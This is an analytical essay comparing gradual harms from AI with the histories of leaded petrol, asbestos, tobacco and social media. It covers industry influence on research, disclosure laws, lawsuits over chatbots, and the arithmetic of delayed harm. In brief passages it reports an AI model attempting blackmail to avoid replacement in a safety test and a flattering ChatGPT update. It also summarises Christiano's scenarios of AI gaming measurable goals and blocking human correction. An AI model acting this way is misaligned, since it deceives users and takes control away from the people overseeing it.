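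AI models change faster than researchers can study them. The trial by OpenAI and MIT tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, less than a year after the results came out. Asbestos researchers also studied conditions that had since changed, but the old factories were dustier than the new ones, so the results tended to overstate the current danger. Studies of older AI models could understate the current harm, because newer models can do more of a beginner's work, or overstate it, because companies may have corrected some of the ways older models encouraged dependence.

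Researchers can partly avoid this by testing a feature instead of a product. For example, the finding that hints are better for learning than answers will probably remain useful after the chatbot in the Turkish experiment is no longer used. Researchers could also agree on a few tests of unaided skill and a few questions about loneliness, and repeat them every year with the same people, whichever AI products those people are using by then.

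The verdicts below describe what researchers could establish about each harm, and how far they have got by December 2026.

| Possible harm | Mechanism | Measure and baseline | Route to attribution | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs for beginners | Clear | Good, from payrolls and surveys that began before 2022 | Difficult, because remote work affected the same jobs | Measurable now. AI is probably part of the cause, but its share is unknown |
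| Lost skill | Clear | Good in a few jobs such as colonoscopy, poor in most | Good, because trials can give or withdraw AI | The easiest to prove. Trials already show weaker learning in the short term, but long-term loss is unproved |
| Emotional reliance | Plausible in both directions | Fair, from established loneliness questionnaires | Good for effects within months, poor for effects over years | Could be settled in part by trials that vary the amount of use |
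| Declining human influence | Argued in theory, with several untested steps | Poor, with no agreed baseline | Very poor, because there is no comparison group | Indicators could give a warning, but proof is unlikely before the harm is advanced |

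## Do AI companies treat evidence of harm as tobacco and lead companies did?

AI companies hold many of the records that researchers need to study gradual harms, so the companies can speed up or slow down the discovery of those harms. They lobby against some rules, pay for academic research and decide who sees their data, as the lead and tobacco companies did. Unlike those companies, they regularly publish failures of their own products.

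Nobody has made public an AI company's equivalent of the tobacco memos. That is only weak evidence of good conduct, because such documents can take decades to come out. The memo that Addison Yeaman wrote for Brown & Williamson in 1963 became public in 1994.

### Lobbying, money and data

In June 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. The next year OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates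 who favour light regulation.

However, the industry is divided. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports candidates who want stronger rules. Lobbying is also poor evidence that a company is hiding something, since makers of harmless products lobby too.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compared the influence of technology and tobacco companies on universities. It found that a large majority of the computer science professors it examined at four leading North American universities had at some time worked for a big technology company or received money from one. It likened NeurIPS, the main AI research conference, to an imagined huge health policy conference where tobacco companies had paid for the event and for many of the speakers' research. Casper and colleagues add that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations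 with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023.

Google's grants to computer scientists are less damning than tobacco's grants to health researchers. Most computer scientists build systems and do not study their effects on people, so they have little chance to hide a harm. Researchers could detect the influence of tobacco grants by comparing results, and scientists with tobacco money were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. A similar comparison for AI would have to check whether studies of jobs, learning or loneliness find less harm when AI companies fund them.

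Two episodes suggest that companies sometimes discourage unwelcome research on AI. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove her name from it. She said Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Five years later *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two employees leaving. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous.

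### What happened to research on social media

Social media is the closest precedent. Its possible harms also build up over years, its makers also hold the data, and two of them, Meta and Google, are major AI developers.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies can distort the science of their products without faking anything. Its simplest example is a company that studies its product, dislikes the result and doesn't publish it. An asbestos firm had to decide to examine its workers' lungs, but a social media company constantly collects data on its users to run the service, so it is more likely to find a harm by accident. Its researchers usually need permission to publish.

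A company can also favour one answer through a study's design. During the American election of 2020, Meta worked with academics on an experiment in which some people stopped using its platform. Votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6 per cent among them. The p-value was 0.015, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers were testing many outcomes, which makes a chance result more likely, so they applied a correction that raised the p-value to 0.076 and did not count the effect as significant.

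Such corrections are good practice, but Meta's own researchers had accepted values up to 0.1 in a study of the platform's benefits to well-being. The effect on votes would have counted as significant by that standard.

Meta also took 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the election research, and the academics' papers did not mention them at first. The experiments therefore tested a platform with less harmful content than usual.

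Because companies control the data, even honest outside researchers can miss a harm. In a later project, Meta agreed to give four laboratories data on teenagers but barred them from asking which posts the teenagers had seen. Meta's internal research had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5 per cent of what teenagers with poor body image saw, compared with 3.3 per cent for other teenagers. A laboratory that knew only how long each teenager spent online would have recorded the same exposure for both groups, so its researchers would probably miss any harm caused by the content.

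#### How many researchers have ties to the companies

In a second paper, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the industry's reach. They collected 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, and searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, taken their money or written papers with their staff within the period each journal's rules cover.

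They found such ties for 49 per cent of the papers, but a tie was visible to readers in only 20 per cent. The remaining 29 per cent is the basis for the headline *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (Kupferschmidt, 2026). Only about one author in five had any tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the years of support.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that about 80 per cent of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This figure is much less certain because reviewers are usually anonymous, so the estimate relies on 82 who had agreed to be named, about 30 per cent of whom had ties. A tie can also be slight, such as an old Microsoft grant to someone reviewing a paper about Twitter.

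An industry tie does not show that anyone changed a result. The paper's best evidence of an effect is in which subjects researchers studied. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves spread information. Holman and Bruner's model of industrial selection, in which companies support honest researchers who already ask convenient questions, predicts this kind of pattern. But papers on mental health, the subject of the lawsuits, had ties about as often as the rest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether company support changes what scientists study or goes to scientists who had already chosen those subjects.

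### The trials of 2026 and Meta's documents

On 24 March 2026, Meta lost a case in New Mexico over harm to children. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta appealed in July.

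A much larger trial, brought by state governments, opened in federal court in California on 18 August and lasted eight days. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas in a separate deal. The DC Office of the Attorney General's *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* (2026) calls the main agreement the largest state consumer-protection settlement apart from those with the tobacco companies in the 1990s. The main agreement still needed a judge's approval when the states announced it.

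The terms address several of the problems that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe. Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's teen social media settlement* reports that an independent auditor will be able to see Meta's raw data, internal documents and messages to check that it keeps its promises. Meta will also share data from users who consent with a new research foundation. IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement* explains that 30 per cent of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits for teenagers and making matching payments. That condition gives Meta a reason to want its rivals regulated too, as DuPont did in 1986.

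These outcomes do not resolve the scientific question. A jury decides whether a product probably harmed one person, and a settlement ends a case without deciding whether it did. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health depends on many factors and cites a 2023 report by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, as evidence of social media's benefits. The report also concluded that existing research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

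The lawsuits have produced much better evidence about Meta's conduct. According to court filings that RNZ (2025) describes, Meta began a study in 2020 called Project Mercury, found causal evidence that its products harmed users' mental health, and stopped the work. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed. That criticism has some merit, since people who know they have quit may report the improvement they expect. But Meta could have published the result with its doubts, or run a better study. An employee worried at the time about acting like tobacco companies, "doing research and knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves".

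Two former Meta researchers testified before the US Senate in September 2025. Sattizahn (2025) said that company lawyers could approve or reject research projects. Meta denied this and said, in a statement that Savage (2025) quotes, that there was nothing controversial about lawyers advising researchers.

Meta had withheld many documents by claiming that they were confidential communications with lawyers. In September 2026 a federal judge ordered it to reconsider that claim for 300 documents, and more documents came out in October. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

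The newly public documents include a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health (Law360, *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*). In others, researchers complain that lawyers were stopping their studies of young people's mental health, and ask whether the lawyers would approve a study that covered only positive outcomes (O'Connor, 2026, *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*). This is hard to reconcile with Meta's denial the previous year.

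Meta also planned to work with the National Academies on an assessment of social media and young people, and hoped to "greatly shape the nature of the questions". If that failed, it would work with another group and make sure the assessment left out the effects of product features. O'Connor gives no evidence that Meta influenced the Academies.

The documents support O'Connor's own research, so she is not a neutral judge. She reports that critics, many of them funded by or working with technology companies, have called the tobacco comparison unfair because social media is not harmful in the way cigarettes are. They may be right about the size of the harm, but the documents concern what Meta did when it suspected harm, which closely resembles what tobacco companies did. Even if Haidt is wrong about teenagers, it would still have been a mistake to stop the studies that could have shown that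 he was.

### What AI companies reveal about themselves

AI developers often report problems with their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a long account of the model's safety tests. In one fictional scenario, the model learned that an engineer planning to replace it was having an affair, and it usually tried to blackmail him. A month earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that caused ChatGPT to flatter users and had explained how its tests missed the problem.

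Some of these disclosures concern gradual harms. Anthropic published the experiment in which programmers who could use AI learned less, and OpenAI helped run and publish the trial that linked heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness. Kehoe's laboratory published nothing as unfavourable to the makers of leaded petrol.

Still, outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish. Meta also published a good deal of research, including findings that Facebook helps people grieve and encourages them to vote. A model that attempts blackmail in a test may impress customers as capable. Evidence that a chatbot makes its regular users lonelier threatens sales more directly, so a company that publishes the blackmail result might still withhold the evidence of loneliness.

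Leaders of AI companies also warn about their products in terms that no cigarette executive used. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two years later Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

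AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group that investigates automated decisions, objects that warnings of catastrophe distract from harms AI already causes, such as unfair decisions about welfare or jobs. On this view, the warnings help AI companies as grants for asbestos research helped the tobacco industry, by directing attention to a different danger, even though that danger may be real.

In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about AI as a threat to human existence became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and false information. The experiments do not rule out that such warnings distract legislators, whose time is limited. The analogy with asbestos is also flawed, because tobacco companies that blamed asbestos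 for lung cancer directed suspicion at another industry's product, whereas Altman and Amodei directed it at their own.

#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had given it internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

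METR could look inside the company and publish a conclusion the company might not have liked. No lead or tobacco company let a critic do anything like this. The US Bureau of Mines, for example, needed Ethyl's approval for its results on leaded petrol.

But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, because the assessment covered the speed of research, and competitors would want that kind of knowledge. Still, readers can't check whether it justified each redaction, and have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. A study of whether chatbots make people lonely would contain few secrets useful to competitors, so a company would have a weaker excuse for redacting it.

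### How much evidence should a rule require?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that governments should require strong evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal" policies, meaning those that are costly or hard to reverse. They proposed that researchers list the main risks, work out how much AI adds to each, list the possible policies, and agree in advance which policy would suit which circumstances.

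Casper and colleagues reply that this standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of the information and have little reason to release anything that would hurt them unless rules require it. Researchers also study what they can measure, and it is easier to test whether a model insults people than what it does to a society over ten years. A government that waits for evidence will therefore tend to neglect gradual harms especially.

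Casper and colleagues show how old the demand for more evidence is by printing three unlabelled quotations and asking readers to guess who wrote them. The sources are a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, Fred Singer writing on climate change in 1990, and members of Congress who opposed California's AI bill in 2024. The three quotations are hard to tell apart. But this shows only that people can use the same words to make a good argument or a bad one. People who opposed bans on harmless products must have asked for more evidence too.

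Casper and colleagues also point out that the article did not disclose that five of the seventeen had ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Li Fei-Fei, for instance, had co-founded the AI company World Labs. Readers should have been told about these ties, but the ties don't refute the argument, just as Ronald Fisher's work as a tobacco consultant didn't refute his.

The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani's group also wanted incident reporting and independent testing, but did not specify what regulators should do to achieve them. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, not with bans based on guesses, and set out 15 goals for such rules.

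Both positions could have been applied together in 1925. Bommasani's standard would have allowed the sale of leaded petrol, but it would also have allowed a law requiring Ethyl to measure lead in street air, which Casper's group would have wanted first. Such a law also needs to specify what will happen when the evidence arrives, which Casper and colleagues think Bommasani's proposal leaves too vague.

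#### The California report

When Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he asked Li and two other experts for advice on regulating AI. This led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Bommasani was one of its two lead writers, so some of the people who had asked for a high standard of evidence now had to explain what should happen before the evidence met that standard.

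Bommasani and colleagues used the cigarette makers' concealment of what they knew as an argument for compulsory disclosure and independent checks on companies' safety claims. They wrote that evidence should include predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as harms already observed. They recommended that governments protect whistleblowers, let outsiders test models safely and set up a system for reporting harmful events after release, like the one doctors use for medicines.

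This is close to what Casper and colleagues had asked for a few months earlier, but it leaves out much of what matters for gradual harm. Bommasani and colleagues focused on the most capable models and explicitly excluded AI's effects on jobs.

### What the law requires in late 2026

California turned much of the advice into law within four months. The European Union already had its AI Act, and New York passed a law similar to California's. The table lists the main duties to disclose risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

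| Place | Duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| European Union | Employers may not punish people who report breaches of the AI Act | August 2026 |
| California | Large developers must publish their safety plans. Developers of the largest models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers | January 2026 |
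| California | Companies that run companion chatbots must publish how they respond to suicidal users | January 2026, with yearly figures from July 2027 |
| New York | Large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| New York | Companion chatbots must direct suicidal users to help and remind people that they are not human | November 2025 |
| United States (federal) | No general duty. An order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to top models | Voluntary |

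Federal agencies require reports about some products that contain AI, such as driverless cars after a crash. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure the effects of companion chatbots on children. Whistleblowers in AI companies mostly rely on older federal laws, such as those that protect people who report fraud against investors. They have needed protection because, until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

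Most of these laws are designed for sudden disasters. California's law on large developers defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Leaded petrol did far more harm than that, but the harm built up gradually. Even when a child lost five IQ points, there was no single incident for a company to report.

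AlgorithmWatch has a point here. The legislators who wrote these laws were thinking mainly of catastrophes, and the laws don't cover harms like a graduate being unable to find a first job. The EU's law is broader, since its definition of a serious risk includes harm to public health and to society as a whole. But the EU has postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, which include software that ranks job applicants, until at least December 2027.

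From July 2027, companies that run companion chatbots in California must report to the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This is a small requirement, but it may be the most useful kind of rule for a gradual harm because officials can track the counts over time, even though the counts will not show what caused anyone's distress.

EU law on online platforms also offers a better model for research access. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest social media platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The AI Act gives them no similar right to AI companies' records.

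### What lawsuits over chatbots have revealed

Lawsuits have so far revealed less about AI companies than about Meta, partly because the AI cases began later. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of the service's characters, killed himself. The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at such an early stage, and the case went ahead. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury examined their internal documents. Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

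In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. Their complaint quotes months of his conversations with ChatGPT and states that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. Both statements could be true, and the two sides can argue over a detailed record of the kind an asbestos worker's family would not have had.

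Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published figures that nobody outside the company could have produced. It estimated that in a given week 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so each figure represents about 1.2 million people.

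The figures have no baseline, so they don't show whether ChatGPT makes anyone more or less likely to consider suicide. About one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, and many would probably mention it to a chatbot whatever the chatbot's effects. To learn more, researchers would need to know whether the share of users who mention suicidal thoughts rises as people use ChatGPT for longer. OpenAI has the records to find out.

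Courts can make a company hand over such records. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, OpenAI objected on privacy grounds to handing over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with the users' names removed. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld the order requiring it to do so. The publishers' lawyers and experts received the conversations but may use them only for the lawsuit, which concerns copying and not harm to users.

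## Does slow accumulation give more time to correct mistakes, or hide them?

Most new AI laws guard against sudden disasters. That priority is reasonable if people can deal with slower changes as they arrive, but researchers who expect AI's effects on society to be gradual disagree about whether people can.

### Two views of gradual change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that slow change leaves time to notice problems and adapt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" even though both transformed society. A laboratory can invent a new method quickly, but companies then have to build products from it, people have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws have to adjust. Each stage can only move so fast, so they expect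 the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They think people can keep control of AI during that time without drastic new policies.

AI does good or harm when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that this gives people many chances to intervene. For example, a doctor who lets a chatbot make diagnoses can be sued for malpractice or lose their licence. They do not claim that anyone can foresee the harms. Most observers were surprised by AI companions and by chatbots that flatter users, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, as the Wildavskys did.

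Narayanan has since said, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that automates the research needed to improve AI. This condition is worth watching because METR found that AI was probably already speeding up Anthropic's research. But faster progress in a laboratory does not by itself make hospitals or courts change faster.

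Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that gradual change can remove the means of correction before anyone sees a reason to use them. They expect institutions to serve people less well as the institutions come to need people less. One reason they give for why nobody would stop this is that life might seem to be improving. The economy could grow, crime could fall and most people could become richer, even as they lost influence over what the economy produced.

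Attempts to fix the problem could also move it elsewhere. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then have less power over the state they relied on for money and protection, because it would no longer depend on their taxes.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *What failure looks like* (2019) by thinking about measurement. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. AI will widen this gap because it can try far more strategies. A police force that used AI to reduce complaints might suppress them, and the worst service would then have the fewest recorded complaints.

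Christiano expects people to notice such failures at first and correct them. Eventually the corrections would become too complicated for people to work out, so people would leave them to AI as well. He thinks there might never be a moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong. Any country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

He says this could happen if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what their operators want, but Kulveit and colleagues think it could happen even if the researchers succeed.

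The history of CFCs is some evidence against the claim that competition prevents restraint. Under the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, a country gained little by staying out. But CFCs gave no country a military advantage, and a country that believed AI would give it one might accept losing a lot of trade.

### The arithmetic of growth and latency

Suppose exposure to a product doubles every *T* years and the harm appears *L* years after exposure. The harm that people see today then comes from the exposure of *L* years ago. Exposure has since doubled *L* ÷ *T* times, so the present exposure, as a multiple of the exposure behind the visible harm, is:

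2^(*L*/*T*)

If exposure to a product doubles every 10 years and the harm takes 30 years to appear, exposure grows eightfold in the meantime. If a health ministry counts 1,000 deaths from the product this year, those deaths result from exposure 30 years ago, and this year's exposure will cause 8,000 deaths 30 years from now.

The same reasoning gives the share of the harm already caused that is still to appear. When exposure doubles steadily, the most recent doubling period accounts for half of all the exposure there has ever been. The period before it accounts for a quarter, and the one before that for an eighth. In the example, the last 30 years account for 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8 of all exposure, and none of the harm from those years is visible yet. For any *T* and *L*, the share still to appear is:

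1 − 2^(−*L*/*T*)

| Exposure doubles every | Harm appears after | Present exposure, as a multiple of the exposure behind visible harm | Harm already caused but still to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30 years | 8 | 87.5% |
| 1 year | 5 years | 32 | About 97% |
| 10 years | 5 years | 1.4 | 29% |

How much of a harm is still hidden when the first cases appear depends only on the ratio of its latency to the time exposure takes to double. If exposure doubles every year, more of a harm that takes five years to appear will be hidden at that point than of one that takes thirty years but whose exposure doubles every ten.

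British asbestos imports grew more than sevenfold between 1931 and 1957, and an asbestos lung cancer takes about that long to appear. The cancers that doctors saw in 1957 therefore came from a period when Britain imported about a seventh as much asbestos. Dust controls had reduced the exposure per tonne in some factories, so exposure probably grew less than imports did.

#### When growth stops

Harm continues after exposure ends. In the first example, if everyone gave up the product at once, the harm still to come would be seven times the harm already seen. In the second example, it would be 31 times.

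In the first example, if exposure levels off, yearly harm keeps rising for another 30 years, until it is eight times as high. Only then does it match the harm that a year of current exposure causes. Even then, about two-thirds of all the harm caused so far has yet to appear, because the 30 years at the highest level involve twice as much exposure as all the years before them.

#### What the formulas assume

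The formulas assume that exposure grows steadily, every unit of exposure does the same harm, every case has the same latency, and harm is recognized as soon as it appears. Real products don't fit any of these assumptions exactly. If half the cases in the first example took 20 years and half took 40, the multiple would fall from 8 to 6.4, because the early cases would give some warning.

Changing other assumptions makes the problem worse. If researchers in the second example needed three more years to prove the cause, exposure would double three more times and the multiple would rise from 32 to 256. Harm might also stay small until damage crosses a threshold. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) suggests this could happen with linked disruptions from AI. Early cases would then be a poor guide to later harm.

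*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, observes that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, researchers would have time to measure the effects of systems already in use, though harm from past use would still have to appear before they could measure it.

Slow accumulation therefore helps only if evidence of harm appears faster than exposure and dependence grow. Slower growth helps when a disease has a fixed latency. If exposure in the first example doubled every 20 years instead of every 10, the multiple would fall from 8 to 2.8.

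But some harms don't become visible after a fixed delay, only once enough of the harm has built up. For example, people might not notice that they had lost political influence until most of them had lost their jobs. If AI spread half as fast, that point would take twice as long to arrive, but society would be just as dependent on AI by then. The extra years would be useful to anyone studying the problem, but would not by themselves provide any extra warning.

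### How fast is exposure to AI growing?

The number of users has grown about as fast as in the second example. ChatGPT had around 100 million users in early 2023 and more than 800 million a week by October 2025, so the number doubled three times in under three years. This pace cannot last, because more than a billion people already use AI and that number can double at most about three more times before it includes everyone on Earth.

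Narayanan and Kapoor object that counting users exaggerates exposure, because having access to a tool is different from using it for something important. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users turned to one on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but many used it for routine work such as transcribing notes they had dictated. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to about 12 per cent in 2024.

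These corrections are fair, but both figures describe the technology before it was good enough to do long tasks alone. In September 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, still called AI a "rounding error in everyday life". That may be true of what most people notice, but employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI had already fallen by then. A job applicant who gets no reply may never know whether AI was involved.

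Others expect adoption to speed up. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters who expect superhuman AI soon, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, because a sufficiently capable system might learn a company's procedures on the job and solve the problems that usually delay new software. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds the evidence mixed. The lack of a large effect on the whole economy could mean that AI is spreading slowly, or that companies are still reorganizing and the effects will come later, as they often have with new technologies.

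The delay before AI's harms become visible varies even more than estimates of how fast AI is spreading. When OpenAI released the flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, users posted examples almost at once, and the company began withdrawing it within days. Even if use was doubling every year, it would have grown by only about 1 per cent in that time. This is the kind of correction that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

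A company that stops hiring beginners in 2026 may not run out of people with ten years' experience until 2036. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies and students may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over, possibly years before it can. By the time the shortage of experienced workers became obvious, many of the people who could have taught beginners would have retired.

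### Where AI differs from the four products

#### Withdrawing software

A company can change an AI model on its own servers in an afternoon, and every user gets the new version. Exposure to a faulty model can therefore end the day the company decides to end it, which makes AI's harms easier to correct. Lead, by contrast, stays in city soil, asbestos stays in roofs, and half of any CFC-12 released is still in the air after about 70 years.

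It applies less well to models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers that make a model work. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, and no company can recall the copies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and want defences that do not depend on controlling the models.

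Withdrawing a model also does not undo people's dependence on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users who had become attached to the older model complained so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Their attachment only delayed the change, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT six months later. Those users had a newer model to switch to, but a hospital that no longer employed anyone who could read scans unaided would find it harder to give up AI altogether.

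On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described the extreme case, in which AI systems do most of the work in a society and have become much more powerful than people. They could then prevent people from taking back control, and most of those "doing anything in the world" would not want the change reversed. That scenario requires systems with their own aims and the power to pursue them. Dependence is a problem well before that, because even an obedient system is hard to give up once nobody remembers how to do its job.

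Being able to withdraw a product easily helps a lot while people can still manage without it, but much less once they depend on it. Collingridge's dilemma applies to software too, although the organization around the software becomes harder to change than the code.

#### General purpose and large benefits

Leaded petrol had one main use, and there were alternatives to it. The same AI model can write software, teach mathematics, rank job applicants and keep someone company. Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) suggests that a use of AI could resemble any of the three products in its title: a weapon, a useful tool that people could also turn into a weapon, or an ordinary product with hidden harms.

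This variety makes harm harder to detect, because a benefit from one use can hide a harm from another in an overall figure. A student might learn more history from a chatbot that explains it and less mathematics from one that does the homework, and the average of the two exam results would show neither effect.

But a general-purpose product like AI is easier to regulate piece by piece than cigarettes were, because nobody could remove the harmful part of a cigarette and keep the rest. A school can allow a chatbot that gives hints and forbid one that gives answers, as the Turkish experiment suggests it should. Rules can let employers use AI to check invoices but not to choose staff.

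The more useful a technology is, the more harm it does to delay it by mistake. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give people time to shape a technology, but object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. If they are right, delaying such cars leads to injuries that would otherwise have been avoided. Asbestos also saved lives by preventing fires, but other materials could do much of that work.

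Large benefits will also make AI harder to control once someone proves a harm, because more people will have reason to defend it. This is a reason to limit particular harmful uses early, before many people depend on them, and leave the beneficial ones alone.

#### Harm that the makers expected

Companies sold CFCs for forty years before anyone suspected that the chemicals could damage the ozone layer. AI companies have warned of serious harm from the start, and researchers were studying AI's effects on jobs, learning and loneliness within three years of ChatGPT's release. People should therefore suspect harms from AI sooner, which makes it less likely to repeat the history of CFCs.

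Slow accumulation may do little to shorten the delay between a warning and its acceptance. William Mansfield Clark warned the US government about leaded petrol before the first gallon went on sale, and fifty years passed before experts accepted the evidence.

A warning can also direct attention to the wrong harm. Knowing that large doses of lead caused palsy and colic did not help doctors notice a child learning slightly more slowly. Similarly, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted the next few years of AI technology remarkably well in 2021 but was mostly wrong about its social effects.

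Christiano also warns that people may understand a danger in general but be unable to agree on its size, and so wait for a serious accident before paying for precautions. If companies are good at fixing small failures, that accident may not come until the systems are powerful enough to cause a disaster. But he is describing AI systems that behave well while they gain influence. When small failures are independent of any larger one, fixing them prevents harm, and a company should not leave them unfixed as a warning.

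#### A product that can influence its judges

Tobacco companies had to hire people to dispute the Surgeon General's warnings, and those people left a record of it in their memos. An AI system talks directly to the users, managers and officials who decide whether it is doing harm, and it could influence their judgment even if nobody intended it to.

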